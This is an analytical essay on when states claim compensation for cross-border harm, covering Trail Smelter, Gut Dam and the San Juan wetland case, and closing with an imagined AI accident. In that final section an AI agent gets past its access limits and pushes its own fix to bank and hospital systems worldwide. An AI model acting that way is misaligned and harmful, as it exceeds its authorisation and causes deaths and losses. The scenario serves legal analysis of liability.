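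For most victims, a lawsuit is too expensive or comes too late. Hundreds of Japanese boats besides the Lucky Dragon had fished in the Pacific during the 1954 nuclear tests, and their crews had no say in the diplomatic notes of January 1955. In 2016 some of these men and their relatives sued their own government in Kochi, accusing it of withholding records of their exposure to radiation. The court dismissed their claim in 2018.

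## Trail Smelter and the few claims that succeeded

Iran and Ecuador settled before any judge ruled on the substance of their claims. In three other disputes, a tribunal ruled on at least part of the claim and the other government paid. Canada paid the United States twice, once for damage from the fumes of a smelter at Trail in British Columbia and once for flood damage linked to a Canadian dam. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica for the damage it caused by digging channels through a wetland.

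### How the smelter dispute reached a tribunal

The smelter at Trail processed lead and zinc in the Columbia River valley, about seven miles north of the border. According to UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952), the United Nations' published text of both arbitral awards, the company built two 409-foot chimneys in the mid-1920s and expanded production. The smelter's sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. Much of the gas drifted down the valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees.

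The victims first sought compensation from the company, as the victims of the Sandoz spill later did. After a farmer named J. H. Stroh complained in 1926, the company investigated, accepted that it was causing damage, and paid a number of farmers over about two years. In August 1928 local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the individual settlements stopped. Some also argued that Washington state law prevented a Canadian company from buying the land or the right to send smoke over it. Because private settlements had ended, the dispute passed to the two governments.

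The United States and Canada first asked for a non-binding report from the International Joint Commission, which they had set up under a 1909 treaty on their boundary waters. In 1931 the commission assessed the damage at $350,000 for the period up to 1 January 1932. The United States complained in 1933 that the fumes were still doing harm, and in April 1935 the two governments signed a treaty about this one smelter. Under the treaty, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000. It also set up a tribunal of three, with one member from each country and a Belgian chairman, to deal with damage from 1932 onwards.

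Under the treaty, the tribunal had to decide whether the smelter had caused damage in Washington since then and what compensation was due, whether it had to stop, what controls it should operate under, and whether any further payment was due because of those controls. The tribunal did not have to decide whether Canada had broken international law. Canada had also promised to carry out the decision, so it could not contest jurisdiction or argue that a private company's fumes were no concern of the state. Malone treats the case as the necessary starting point for any analysis of Soviet liability for Chernobyl, but points out that the two governments drafted the treaty specifically for this conflict.

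When the tribunal awarded money in 1938, it declined to say whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty under general international law. It stated the no-harm rule, the passage lawyers quote from the case, only in 1941, when it turned to the smelter's future operation. The rule did not decide any payment, and the tribunal limited it to serious and clearly proven injury by fumes. Malone concludes from the case that a state can be responsible for pollution by private companies, but that the claimant must show material damage, not just that fumes crossed the border.

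### What the tribunal paid for and what it refused

The United States claimed $2,100,011.17, including interest, for the period since 1932. The tribunal awarded less than 4 per cent of that: $78,000, of which $16,000 was for timber and the rest for farmland and other land. Including the earlier $350,000, Canada paid $428,000 plus a little interest. The dispute lasted 15 years, from Stroh's complaint to the final award.

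The evidence was unusually good. Both governments had run automatic recorders that measured sulphur dioxide in the valley, and both had exposed plants to the gas in experiments. The expert witnesses still contradicted each other. The Americans generally blamed the fumes for the poor state of the trees, while the Canadians blamed insects, disease, drought, bad logging and fires.

The tribunal's members toured the valley and concluded that the gas moved down it in a higher stream of air and mixed with the air below, typically when the morning sun warmed the ground. Witnesses on both sides had thought that surface winds carried the gas, but recorders many miles apart often registered it at almost the same moment.

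The tribunal estimated the loss by comparing crop yields inside and outside the affected area and using the recorder data, weather records and census figures. It relied on a Canadian witness's surveys for timber because they were the most detailed. It followed a US Supreme Court rule that damages may be "only approximate" if the evidence supports a reasonable inference. Without such a rule, a polluter would benefit whenever its damage was hard to measure.

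Despite the rule, the tribunal rejected the weaker parts of the claim. It found no proof of damage to orchards or to property in the town of Northport, and none to livestock beyond the loss of feed. It also rejected the claim for trade that local businesses lost because farmers had less to spend, calling such losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain".

The tribunal also refused to make Canada pay for the American government's investigations, which the United States had at first presented as damages for the violation of its sovereignty. It held that the cost of proving a claim is not part of the damage, and it knew of no case in which a government had recovered such costs. The United States spent about $128,000 on the investigations from 1932 to 1940, more than the $78,000 it won.

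The controls on the smelter probably helped the farmers more than the compensation did. After a trial period of nearly three years supervised by two scientists, the tribunal set hourly limits on sulphur emissions that depended on the season, the wind and the turbulence of the air. Emissions had fallen to about 3,250 tons a month by 1939, a third of their peak, as the company began to recover sulphur from its fumes. The United States claimed another $34,807 for damage between October 1937 and October 1940, but the tribunal found that the United States had not proved any damage in that period.

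### Gut Dam

At the start of the twentieth century, Canada wanted to dam a channel of the St Lawrence River to improve navigation. One end of the dam would rest on an American island, so Canada needed American consent, which Congress gave in 1902. According to the US National Archives' *Lake Ontario Claims Tribunal United States and Canada*, one condition was that Canada would pay for any damage from building or operating the dam.

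Nobody made a substantial claim until 1951 and 1952, when storms and floods damaged property on the south shore of Lake Ontario, upstream of the dam. The owners complained to Congress, and several sued Canada in American courts. Canada put off negotiations until those suits were over. The courts dismissed the suits for lack of jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision.

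In 1962 Congress told a domestic commission to start accepting claims, which put some pressure on both governments. The Canada Treaty Series' *Boundary waters (Gut Dam)* (1969) records that they signed an agreement on 25 March 1965 to set up a tribunal. The tribunal came into existence in October 1966 and concluded that the dam had caused only part of the damage, so Canada owed only partial compensation. In 1968, before the tribunal had decided what any individual claim was worth, the governments negotiated a lump sum of $350,000. The American agent in the case had files on 230 claims, so the settlement averaged about $1,500 per claim, and the owners had waited some 16 years for it.

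Canada's old promise made this an easier claim than any that followed an industrial accident. The United States had to show only that the dam had caused the damage, not that Canada had built or run it carelessly. The United States had obtained the promise because Canada needed its permission to build. A government does not normally need its neighbours' consent to plan a reactor or license a chemical warehouse on its own soil, so the neighbours have no comparable chance to make payment a condition.

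### A price for six hectares of wetland

In October 2010 Nicaragua began dredging the San Juan River, sent soldiers into a wetland of about three square kilometres that Costa Rica also claimed, and dug a channel through it. Costa Rica sued a month later at the ICJ, whose jurisdiction both countries had accepted through the Pact of Bogotá and by other means. In 2011 the Court ordered both governments to keep their personnel out, but Nicaragua dug two more channels in 2013.

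The International Court of Justice first awarded compensation for environmental damage in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018). In December 2015 the Court ruled that the disputed land belonged to Costa Rica and that Nicaragua had to compensate it for material damage. The Court gave the two governments a year to agree on a sum. They didn't agree, so the Court set the amount on 2 February 2018, more than seven years after the case began.

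| | Costa Rica's claim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Lost environmental goods and services | $2.82 million | $120,000.00 |
| Restoration of the wetland | $57,634 | $2,708.39 |
| Costs and expenses | $3.83 million | $236,032.16 |
| Interest before the judgment | $501,997 | $20,150.04 |
| Total | $7.21 million | $378,890.59 |

Costa Rica received about 5 per cent of what it had asked for, but this was still twice the $188,504 that Nicaragua had said was the most it could owe.

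The two governments agreed that damage to nature deserved compensation in its own right, and that the affected area measured 6.19 hectares. They disagreed about how to value the damage. Costa Rica added up the value of the goods and services that the wetland had provided, such as timber, carbon storage, flood protection and wildlife habitat. Where it had no local price, it used values from studies of other places, including Mexico, Thailand and the Philippines. It assumed that recovery would take 50 years.

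The carbon figure shows how such a method can inflate a claim. Costa Rica valued the wetland's carbon storage and air quality at almost $15,000 per hectare for the first year and counted the loss over all 50 years. At its own discount rate of 4 per cent, that item alone comes to about $2 million. Nicaragua objected that the figure was the value of all the carbon stored in a hectare, which can be released only once.

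Nicaragua's own method estimated the cost of protecting an equivalent area until the damaged one recovered. It used $309 per hectare per year, the rate at which Costa Rica pays landowners to conserve habitat, and arrived at no more than $34,987. The Court rejected this method because those payments compensate landowners for giving up other uses of their land and do not measure the value of a protected wetland.

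The Court found that Nicaragua had felled nearly 300 trees and cleared vegetation, which left the wetland with less timber and other raw materials, less carbon storage and less habitat. But Costa Rica had not shown that the wetland now gave less protection against natural hazards, and the channels had refilled with soil. The Court valued the losses it accepted through an "overall assessment" of the ecosystem instead of pricing each service separately.

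In practice, the Court started from $84,296, a fallback figure Nicaragua had calculated by correcting Costa Rica's method. The Court said this undervalued raw materials, wildlife and future carbon storage, and raised the total to $120,000 without explaining how much it added for each. To justify an approximate figure, it quoted the same passage on uncertain damages that the Trail tribunal had used 80 years earlier.

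The judges were much more exact about expenses. They corrected a multiplication error in a bill for boat fuel and struck out $3,706.41 for "boarding" that Costa Rica had not explained. Most of the award for expenses, $185,414.56, was for a dyke that Costa Rica built across one of the channels and for flights to check on it. The Court refused to pay the regular salaries of officials, or the costs of two new police stations, because the stations were not built to monitor Nicaragua's activities. It did pay for some satellite images and inspection flights, a kind of cost that the Trail tribunal had refused altogether.

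Maunder (2025), in *Crafting Standardization*, argues that the Court should have set out a method that later claimants could follow, and proposes a standard framework drawn from national laws and treaties. The criticism is fair, because a government with a damaged forest could not tell from the judgment whether to expect $20,000 a hectare or $2,000. But a fixed formula would have been hard to defend on this evidence, since nobody had recorded the full condition of the wetland before the digging, and its parts recover at different speeds.

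According to the human rights network ESCR-Net, Nicaragua told the Court that it had paid the full amount on 8 March 2018, more than three weeks before the deadline. Britain's award against Albania had taken over four decades to settle.

### What the successful claims had in common

In all three cases, the source state had accepted the tribunal. Nicaragua had consented before its dispute with Costa Rica began. Canada agreed to the tribunals in its two cases after the damage had happened, which few source states have been willing to do. Canada also relied on a form of prior consent, a treaty on damage by space objects, in its own claim against the Soviet Union over the satellite Cosmos 954, which was settled for C$3 million.

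The harm in each case also had a known source, which was one smelter, one dam or one set of channels. The parties argued over how much of the damage it had caused. This was difficult to determine at Trail, where an American smelter in Northport had damaged the same forests until 1921, and on Lake Ontario, where storms had caused part of the harm. But scientists only had to study one valley, one lakeshore or a few hectares of wetland.

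The amounts were also small. In 2018 prices, the three claimants together received roughly $11 million, far less than West Germany paid its own farmers and traders after Chernobyl. A government can pay a sum like that without much trouble at home, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a state would obey an award for billions.

The governments also expected to go on dealing with each other. The Trail tribunal said that both countries had an equal interest in fair compensation for proven damage and in the rejection of unproven claims, because an American company might one day injure Canadians. The same prospect of a claim in return gave British ministers a reason to hold back after Chernobyl, but it gave Canada and the United States a reason to want a careful tribunal, perhaps because they already had a joint commission and a long habit of settling border problems through it. Ecuador's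 case against Colombia, which had an agreed court and a single known source, also ended in payment once the two governments were on better terms.

Costa Rica's success is the least useful guide to what happens after an accident. The case began as a border dispute, and Nicaragua had sent its own workers and soldiers onto land that turned out to be Costa Rican. Entering the land was itself unlawful, so Costa Rica did not have to prove that Nicaragua had failed to take reasonable care.

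Nicaragua had meanwhile brought a claim that was closer to ordinary transboundary harm. It complained that Costa Rica was damaging the San Juan River by building a road along its bank, and the Court heard the two cases together. In 2015 the judges found that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's environmental impact before starting work. But they also found that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, so it received no compensation.

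## What explains the pattern across the cases

In six of the ten main disputes described so far, the source state paid some money. In the other four (Chernobyl, Sandoz, Baia Mare and COVID-19), no government pursued an interstate claim, and the source state paid little or nothing abroad. The table compares all ten. "Reciprocal exposure" means the risk that other states could use the affected state's legal argument against it. The entries in that column are rough judgements.

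| Case | Identified source | Available forum | Reciprocal exposure | Solvent private payer | Who paid in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | One Soviet reactor | None | High: reactors, acid rain | None | Affected states, farmers and traders |
| Sandoz | One warehouse | Arbitration under the Rhine convention | High: similar chemical plants | Sandoz and its insurer | Sandoz and its insurer |
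| Baia Mare | One dam | Arbitration under the Danube convention | Low to moderate | None | Hungary and its fishing businesses |
| COVID-19 | Outbreak in Wuhan, origin disputed | Doubtful route through the WHO constitution | High: an outbreak can begin anywhere | None | Victims and their own governments |
| Lucky Dragon | One bomb test | None | Low | None | United States |
| Iran Air 655 | One warship | ICJ, jurisdiction disputed | Low | None | United States |
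| Herbicide spraying | Colombian spray planes | ICJ | Low | Possibly the spraying contractor | Colombia |
| Trail Smelter | One smelter | Special tribunal, after the damage | Moderate | The smelting company | The company at first, then Canada |
| Gut Dam | One dam | Special tribunal, after the damage | Moderate | None | Canada |
| San Juan wetland | Three channels | ICJ | High: Nicaragua sued over a road | None | Nicaragua |

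### Courts, law and proof

The explanation governments have given most openly is the lack of a court. West Germany gave it after Chernobyl, and the table partly supports it. A tribunal or a pending case existed in five of the six cases where the source state paid, the exception being the Lucky Dragon. But Switzerland and Romania had also consented to arbitration by treaty, and their neighbours never used it, so a forum helps but is not enough to make states bring claims.

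A forum can also exist because the source state is willing to pay. Canada is unlikely to have agreed to its two special tribunals if it had been determined to pay nothing. Zeidan (2012), in *State Responsibility and Liability for Environmental Damage Caused by Nuclear Accidents*, recommends an international court for nuclear disputes. Such a court could hear a case like Chernobyl only if the source state had joined it, and the governments with the most dangerous reactors have the most reason not to join.

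Doubtful law does not seem to be the main obstacle, because claims did not become more common as the law became clearer. The ICJ confirmed the no-harm rule ten years after Chernobyl. Hungary could later rely on that rule and on two treaties, but it still brought no claim against Romania.

Some lawyers see a claim as a last resort even when they think it would succeed. Suttenberg's *Who Pays?* (2016) imagines a severe accident at a privately owned French nuclear plant that contaminates the Black Forest. The nuclear liability treaties would make the operator pay, but Suttenberg considers them workable only for cross-border environmental damage below about $1 billion. Beyond that, the clean-up would probably cost more than the operator's insurance and assets could cover. Germany could then claim the rest from France, and Suttenberg thinks it should win, but only after years of complicated litigation.

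Miller (2023), in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm*, applies the principle from the Trail Smelter award to COVID-19 and considers whether regulatory failure in China could make the Chinese state responsible. No government has made that argument in a claim. Legal doubt may have discouraged a few claims, but it does not explain well why states sued in some of the cases in the table and not in others. The law was about as uncertain for Colombia's herbicide as for Romania's cyanide, but only Ecuador sued.

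The strength of the proof has mostly affected how much claimants received. Claimants won about 4 per cent of what they had asked for at Trail and about 5 per cent in the San Juan wetland case. In the Sandoz and Baia Mare cases, scientists had very strong evidence because they had tracked the poison down a river, but no interstate claim followed. COVID-19 is the only case in which the source is seriously disputed.

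Proof becomes much harder when several states contribute to the same harm. A post on a Columbia Law School blog proposes joint and several liability for climate damage, which would let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. This would help claimants, but it would also give governments a new reason to refuse a court's jurisdiction, because they might have to pay for other countries' emissions.

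### What a claimant puts at risk

British ministers worried about acid rain when they considered a claim over Chernobyl, and the Rhine states had chemical plants much like the one that burned at Schweizerhalle. Alan Boyle, who co-wrote the textbook *International Law and the Environment*, gives similar reasons for the lack of claims after Chernobyl: states with nuclear plants did not want to set a precedent, the legal basis of a claim was uncertain, and no suitable treaty bound the Soviet Union.

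A government may also want to protect its own industry, even if no foreign state is likely to sue. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains that in the early years of nuclear power, owners, builders and suppliers feared that claims after an accident would bankrupt them, which held back investment. Governments therefore replaced ordinary liability law with special rules. Only the operator was liable, whoever had caused the accident, so suppliers didn't need lawyers or insurance against victims' claims. A government that had limited its own industry's liability had little reason to argue for unlimited liability abroad.

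Fear of setting a precedent may have been enough to stop Britain from claiming compensation from the Soviet Union, but it can't explain why no country claimed, whereas the lack of a court affected them all. Austria, Denmark, Ireland and Norway had no nuclear power stations in 1986, and so no such industry to protect, yet they didn't claim either. Norway even stood to gain from a strict precedent, because British sulphur was falling on its lakes.

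Reciprocity can also make claims easier, as it did at Trail. Hsu and Parrish, in *Litigating Canada-U.S. Transboundary Harm*, describe how Canada and the United States have long avoided disputes with each other, and examine the threat that a suit in one direction will lead to suits in the other.

In *Golden Rules for Transboundary Pollution* (1997), the American law professor Thomas Merrill proposed a way to limit that threat. States would judge pollution that crosses a border by the standards they apply to pollution at home. West Germany could then have demanded catch basins at Swiss warehouses only if it required them at its own. Claims would be less dangerous for a careful state, but victims would get nothing if both countries were equally careless.

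The need for the source state's cooperation fits the European cases well, because the affected states wanted its help in preventing the next accident. But a lawsuit does not always make cooperation harder. Ecuador obtained limits on spraying by suing Colombia. In 2003, Malaysia took Singapore to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea over land reclamation in the strait between them. While the case was pending, the two governments agreed to sponsor a joint study by independent experts, and Singapore promised to share information and consult Malaysia (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026, *Pollution*).

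Malaysia and Ecuador were both trying to change something that was still going on, which gives a state a reason to sue even when it expects little money. The Trail fumes and Nicaragua's channels were also continuing or repeated acts. Argentina sued Uruguay over two pulp mills on their shared river, and in 2010 the ICJ held that Uruguay had approved construction before the two governments had finished consulting. Argentina received no damages because it had not proved substantial harm, but it did obtain a ruling on how Uruguay should have behaved. None of the three industrial accidents was a continuing or repeated act. An accident is over by the time a government can claim for it, and usually only compensation is left to win.

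### Victims' influence and the private route

Victims who are few, organised and able to reach politicians have generally done better. The American farmers near Trail and the property owners on Lake Ontario got their government to take up their claims, while the Marshall Islanders had no government of their own to do so.

But victims with influence at home do not necessarily get their government to make a claim abroad. West German farmers were organised enough to get money from their own government within weeks, which gave them less reason to demand that it sue Moscow. A domestic scheme is quicker for victims and avoids a dispute with the other state, though taxpayers bear the cost. The lack of claims over COVID-19 is also hard to explain by the weakness of the victims, because almost every voter in the world had suffered from the pandemic in some way. Politicians made threats, but no government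 went further.

The easier private route best explains Sandoz, and it also explains what happened later at Trail. In *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco*, Americans complained about the same smelter's pollution in the United States. *On the Borderline* (Collins, 2021) reports that they passed over the "relatively toothless" environmental agreements between the two countries and sued the Canadian company in American courts. In 2018 an appeals court confirmed that those courts had jurisdiction over it.

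A company can be the easiest party to sue without being the one most responsible. For decades, untreated sewage from Tijuana in Mexico has flowed into southern California. Qaderi (2026) argues in *Toxic Accountability* that the governments plead immunity and the binational boundary commission cites the limits in its treaty, which leaves private contractors as the available defendants. Qaderi considers the litigation largely ineffective. Hungary sued Aurul, which was also easy to take to court but had too little money to cover the claim.

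Günther Handl (1980) described this danger long before the Baia Mare spill, in *State Liability for Accidental Transnational Environmental Damage by Private Persons*. He wrote that governments were making private companies more accountable by opening their courts to foreign victims and sometimes requiring operators to hold enough money to pay claims. But some dangerous businesses consist of a single ship or plant, and he thought that trying to make the owners behind such a company pay offered "at best, a dubious prospect of compensation". He therefore discussed direct state liability, under which a state that lets a private company create risks for other countries must compensate them if the activity causes damage.

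Governments mostly rejected that idea, so the private route was partly their own choice, and they have not developed it very well. Sachs (2008) notes in *Beyond the Liability Wall* that states had negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few had entered into force.

Sachs blames the failure of liability treaties on conflicts between rich and developing states, terms that governments found too onerous, and high negotiating costs for a low expected return. The theory doesn't address why states don't sue, but the last reason applies there too. A government that expects little from a claim will not spend much on bringing one, or on negotiating a treaty that would make claims easier to bring.

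### A decision rule

These explanations fit into one simple calculation. A government should claim if

chance of a forum × chance of winning × chance of collecting × damage − legal cost − diplomatic and reciprocal cost

is greater than what it can get otherwise. Each chance assumes that the claim has passed the previous stage, so the chance of winning means the chance once a tribunal has agreed to hear the case. "Damage" means losses that a tribunal would compensate, which excludes much of what farmers lose when shoppers stop buying safe food. The alternative includes only what the government would give up by claiming. If a company would pay the victims in any case, its payment reduces the damage left to claim but is not a reason to spare the source state.

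Suppose a chemical spill causes $400 million of damage downstream (all numbers here are invented). The affected state has a 50 per cent chance of finding a forum, a 60 per cent chance of winning if it does, and an 80 per cent chance of collecting if it wins. Its overall chance of collecting is therefore 24 per cent, so the claim is worth $96 million on average. After subtracting $10 million in legal costs and the $50 million that the government estimates a quarrel with its neighbour would cost, the claim is worth $36 million. The company offers $60 million if the government drops the matter, so the government accepts. The table shows how other assumptions change the decision.

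| Invented scenario | Average award | After costs | Alternative | Claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company offers to settle | $96 million | $36 million | $60 million | No |
| The same, but a treaty guarantees a tribunal | $192 million | $132 million | $60 million | Yes |
| The company is bankrupt and offers nothing | $96 million | $36 million | $0 | Yes |
| The company is bankrupt, and a quarrel would cost $100 million | $96 million | −$14 million | $0 | No |

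The first three terms are multiplied together, so if either chance is close to zero, even a huge loss can be not worth claiming for. But a large enough expected award can outweigh the diplomatic costs. Nobody knows the numbers in the real cases, but the record suggests which term mattered most.

| Case | Claim or settlement? | Term that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | No claim | Chance of a forum, close to zero |
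| Sandoz | No interstate claim | The alternative, because Sandoz was willing to pay |
| Baia Mare | No interstate claim | Probably diplomatic cost, since Hungary needed Romania's help |
| COVID-19 | No claim | Chance of collecting, and the cost of Chinese retaliation |
| Lucky Dragon | Negotiated payment | No forum, and an acceptable alternative of $2 million |
| Iran Air 655 | Claim, then settlement | Low diplomatic cost, since there were no relations to lose |
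| Herbicide spraying | Claim, then settlement | A forum, and low diplomatic cost after a break in relations |
| Trail Smelter | Claim and award | A forum, because Canada agreed to one |
| Gut Dam | Claim, then settlement | Chance of winning, because Canada had promised to pay |
| San Juan wetland | Claim and award | A forum, and low diplomatic cost during a border dispute |

States in these cases tended to claim when relations were either very good or already bad. Canada and the United States could run a tribunal without much harm to their friendship. Iran and Ecuador had no diplomatic relations with the source state when they sued. Hungary and the Rhine states were in between, because they got on well enough with the source state to expect its help and had something to lose by suing it.

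Baia Mare fits the rule least well. Hungary could have taken a claim of about $100 million to a treaty tribunal. With the example's invented chances of winning and collecting, arbitration was worth $48 million on average, or $38 million after legal costs. On that calculation, not claiming made sense only if Hungary valued Romania's goodwill at more than $38 million. It may have done so, but it may also have expected Aurul to pay, or never have made such a calculation. Foreign ministries do not bear farmers' losses, so they may give those losses less weight than an economist would.

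Claims can also become harder to collect as they grow larger and more important to the victims. A state is much less likely to pay trillions than a few hundred thousand dollars, and much more likely to retaliate. If the size of the demand did not affect the chances of success, even one chance in ten thousand of recovering the Henry Jackson Society's figure of £3.2 trillion for COVID-19 would be worth £320 million, far more than any lawyer would cost. Estimates of Chernobyl's total cost over two decades reached hundreds of billions of dollars, which the OECD and IAEA volume describes as beyond the means of anyone a court might have held liable.

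The rule also leaves out money from settlements. To cover cases like Iran's and Ecuador's, the chance of winning has to include the chance of a settlement.

### Songhua and Fukushima

The rule has so many terms that it can explain almost any outcome in hindsight, so it is worth testing on two cases that were not used to build it.

On 13 November 2005 an explosion at a Chinese state-owned chemical plant in Jilin put about 100 tons of benzene and nitrobenzene into the Songhua River, which flows into the Amur and on into Russia. A member of Russia's upper house said that Russia would sue in international courts because China was unlikely to pay voluntarily, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *China's Chemical Spill Irritates Relations with Russia*. The rule predicts that Russia would not sue. Neither country accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and both governments valued what they called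 a strategic partnership. China apologised on 26 November, opened a hotline and let Russian experts inspect the plant. The damage also turned out to be small. The governor of Khabarovsk expected to spend 200 million roubles (about $7 million), and by late December officials were finding pollution well below the permitted limits near the city. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Damage Control for Russia and China After Chemical Spill* (2006) reports that Russian officials stopped talking about a right to compensation soon after the slick reached the border. The timing suggests that diplomacy mattered as well as the low readings. On 16 December, before those readings, President Putin's envoy publicly corrected the governor, saying that the damage had to be assessed before any claim. The two countries kept a claim possible for a while by dividing each water sample into three, with one part for a possible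 arbitration. China's environment agency fined the company 1 million yuan ($125,000), which Dialogue Earth's *Maximum fine for Songhua River polluter* describes as the legal maximum. Russia did not sue, as the rule predicts, but the lack of a forum, the small damage and diplomacy all made a claim less likely, so the case can't show which of them was decisive.

Fukushima is a better test, because a forum was available for at least part of the harm. After a tsunami wrecked the nuclear plant in March 2011, radioactive material spread mostly over the Pacific, and more than 50 countries and regions restricted food from Japan. Japan, China and South Korea all belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for compulsory arbitration of many disputes about marine pollution. None of Japan's neighbours brought a claim for compensation. In 2021 South Korea's president told officials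 to look into a case before the law of the sea tribunal over Japan's plan to release treated water from the plant, but the government did not file one. Under the rule, the main reasons were low provable damage, since radiation levels in neighbouring countries were very low, and a good alternative, since a government can ban imports at once without a court or the other state's consent. The dispute that did reach an international panel was brought by Japan, which challenged South Korea's restrictions on its fish at the World Trade Organization. Japan largely won in 2018 but lost on the main points on appeal in 2019. The Soviet Union had complained about such bans in 1986, but Japan was able to sue over them as a source state.

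### What the silence proves about the law

Customary international law binds states without a treaty. It develops when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law, so the rarity of claims matters beyond past accidents. If states had a customary right to compensation, one might expect them to use it. Because they rarely do, sceptics conclude that no duty to compensate exists. Others argue that states have the right but choose not to enforce it.

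The *Lotus* judgment of 1927, about a collision at sea, supports the second view. France argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign sailors for such accidents and that this proved they had no right to. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, answered that it proved at most that states had often abstained, not that they had felt obliged to. Likewise, a government that makes no claim because it expects no payment has not conceded that it was owed nothing.

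The International Law Commission took a compatible position in its 2018 conclusions on customary law. A state's failure to react to a practice over time can count as accepting it as law, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. West Germany, Britain and Switzerland did react after Chernobyl. West Germany and Britain later gave the difficulty of collecting the money as their main reason for not claiming compensation.

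Legal Planet's *Why Don't States Implement the Polluter Pays Principle* (2019) separates what states can do from what they are entitled to do. Without a central enforcer, a state can let its pollution cross a border, and its neighbour cannot physically block it. The post rejects the idea that states therefore start with a right to pollute unless a treaty says otherwise.

The sceptics have a stronger argument about payment without fault, because governments objected to strict liability rather than just staying silent about it. Boyle finds strict liability hard to reconcile with what states did after Chernobyl. *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* quotes the Commission's own conclusion that the trend towards compensation was "pragmatic rather than grounded in a consistent concept of liability". Payments such as the one for the Lucky Dragon do little to help the other side,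 because the payer expressly left legal liability out of them.

Criddle and Fox-Decent nevertheless write, citing the Trail Smelter award, that when cross-border harm does occur, states must act to limit it and provide compensation. The award cannot support such a general rule, because Canada had agreed by treaty to let the tribunal decide what compensation was due. The rule also goes further than the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion, which made reparation depend on a breach.

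Each side is therefore right about a different duty. States still have a duty to compensate for harm caused by a lack of due care, even though they have rarely claimed such compensation in the past forty years. But a state that took every reasonable precaution probably owes nothing unless it has agreed to pay by treaty. The lack of claims after Chernobyl is weak evidence about what a careful state owes, since Soviet experts had admitted that the plant's staff broke the rules.

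### A small and hand-picked set

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of causes that tend to occur together. Neighbours that share a river, for instance, usually also have a treaty, similar industries and a need for each other's help. The selection is also biased. Sandoz and Chernobyl were included because they are famous, and the Trail Smelter and San Juan cases because the claimants won, which is rare. A count of "six out of ten" therefore can't be used to estimate how often source states pay.

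These cases don't include confidential settlements. A government that pays its neighbour privately leaves no judgment or published exchange of notes, and one that is talked out of a claim before announcing it leaves even less of a record. Compensation between states is therefore probably less rare than it looks, though a payment on the scale of Chernobyl's damage would be hard to hide.

The evidence about motives is also uneven, because Britain gave reasons for its restraint while Hungary's have to be inferred. Even stated reasons may just be the easiest to give in public. A minister can tell parliament that the other side would never pay, but is less likely to admit that the government fears a claim over its own power stations. A firmer test would compare the affected states that claimed with those that did not, across every accident since 1945 that did serious damage abroad, including those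 that led to no dispute.

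## Who would pay after a cross-border AI catastrophe

No government has publicly brought an interstate claim over harm from an AI system, so the best evidence comes from the older cases and from accidents with ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies alone lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover at most a fifth of that. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike, but no government asked the United States to pay.

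### An imaginary accident

Suppose a company in one country sells access to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision. The agent runs in a data centre in a second country. A contractor in a third country tells it to repair a client's network. The agent finds a flaw in software that banks and hospitals use around the world, gets past the limits on its access, and installs its own repair on every machine it can reach. The repair disables payment and hospital systems in twenty countries. On the first evening, engineers at a bank trace the traffic to the data centre and warn the authorities there, who wait two days before ordering the data centre to cut the agent off.

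The figures are invented too. The accident costs $40 billion: $24 billion in lost trade because customers cannot pay, $10 billion for system repairs, and $6 billion for 600 deaths, injuries and hospitals' extra costs. Half of each kind of loss comes from machines that the agent reached after the warning. The developer has $500 million of liability insurance and $8 billion in other assets that creditors could seize.

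The agent's behaviour is plausible. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

### An interstate claim

Any of the twenty governments could bring an interstate claim, but it would first have to choose a source state. This could be the country of the developer, the data centre or the contractor. After Chernobyl, the only candidate was the Soviet Union, whose government owned the plant.

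An AI company's conduct does not normally count as its government's, though it might if a ministry had used an AI agent itself or had directed the company's work. Otherwise, an agent's actions are "not directly attributable to a state", according to *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI. A claimant would then have to show that a government failed to take due care. The article says only that international law "arguably" imposes this duty on states where companies develop and run agents.

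Due diligence depends largely on what a government knew and what it could do. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that a state must have power over the source of the risk and must be aware of the risk or anticipate it. In 2021 a UN group of government experts said that a state has the required knowledge in cyberspace if it is aware of the harmful activity or has been notified of it in good faith. The experts did not ask governments to monitor all activity on their networks.

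By that standard, the country with the data centre has the weakest defence. Its authorities had a specific warning and could have stopped the agent with a telephone call. The contractor's country had no warning, and few governments supervise what an IT contractor types into a commercial service.

The case against the developer's country depends on what its regulators knew, or should have known, before the agent went on sale. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, argued in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* that due diligence has long required states to look vigilantly for risks. He also argued that technological capability raises the standard of what a state should know, and that each state's abilities should count. On this view, a rich country with its own AI experts could not excuse itself by saying it had never tested the agent.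 That is sensible, because otherwise a government could protect itself from claims by choosing not to look for risks.

The September call might also help a claimant. A government could hardly argue that nobody foresaw an agent breaking into other people's systems if its prime minister had signed a statement saying that AI systems had already done so.

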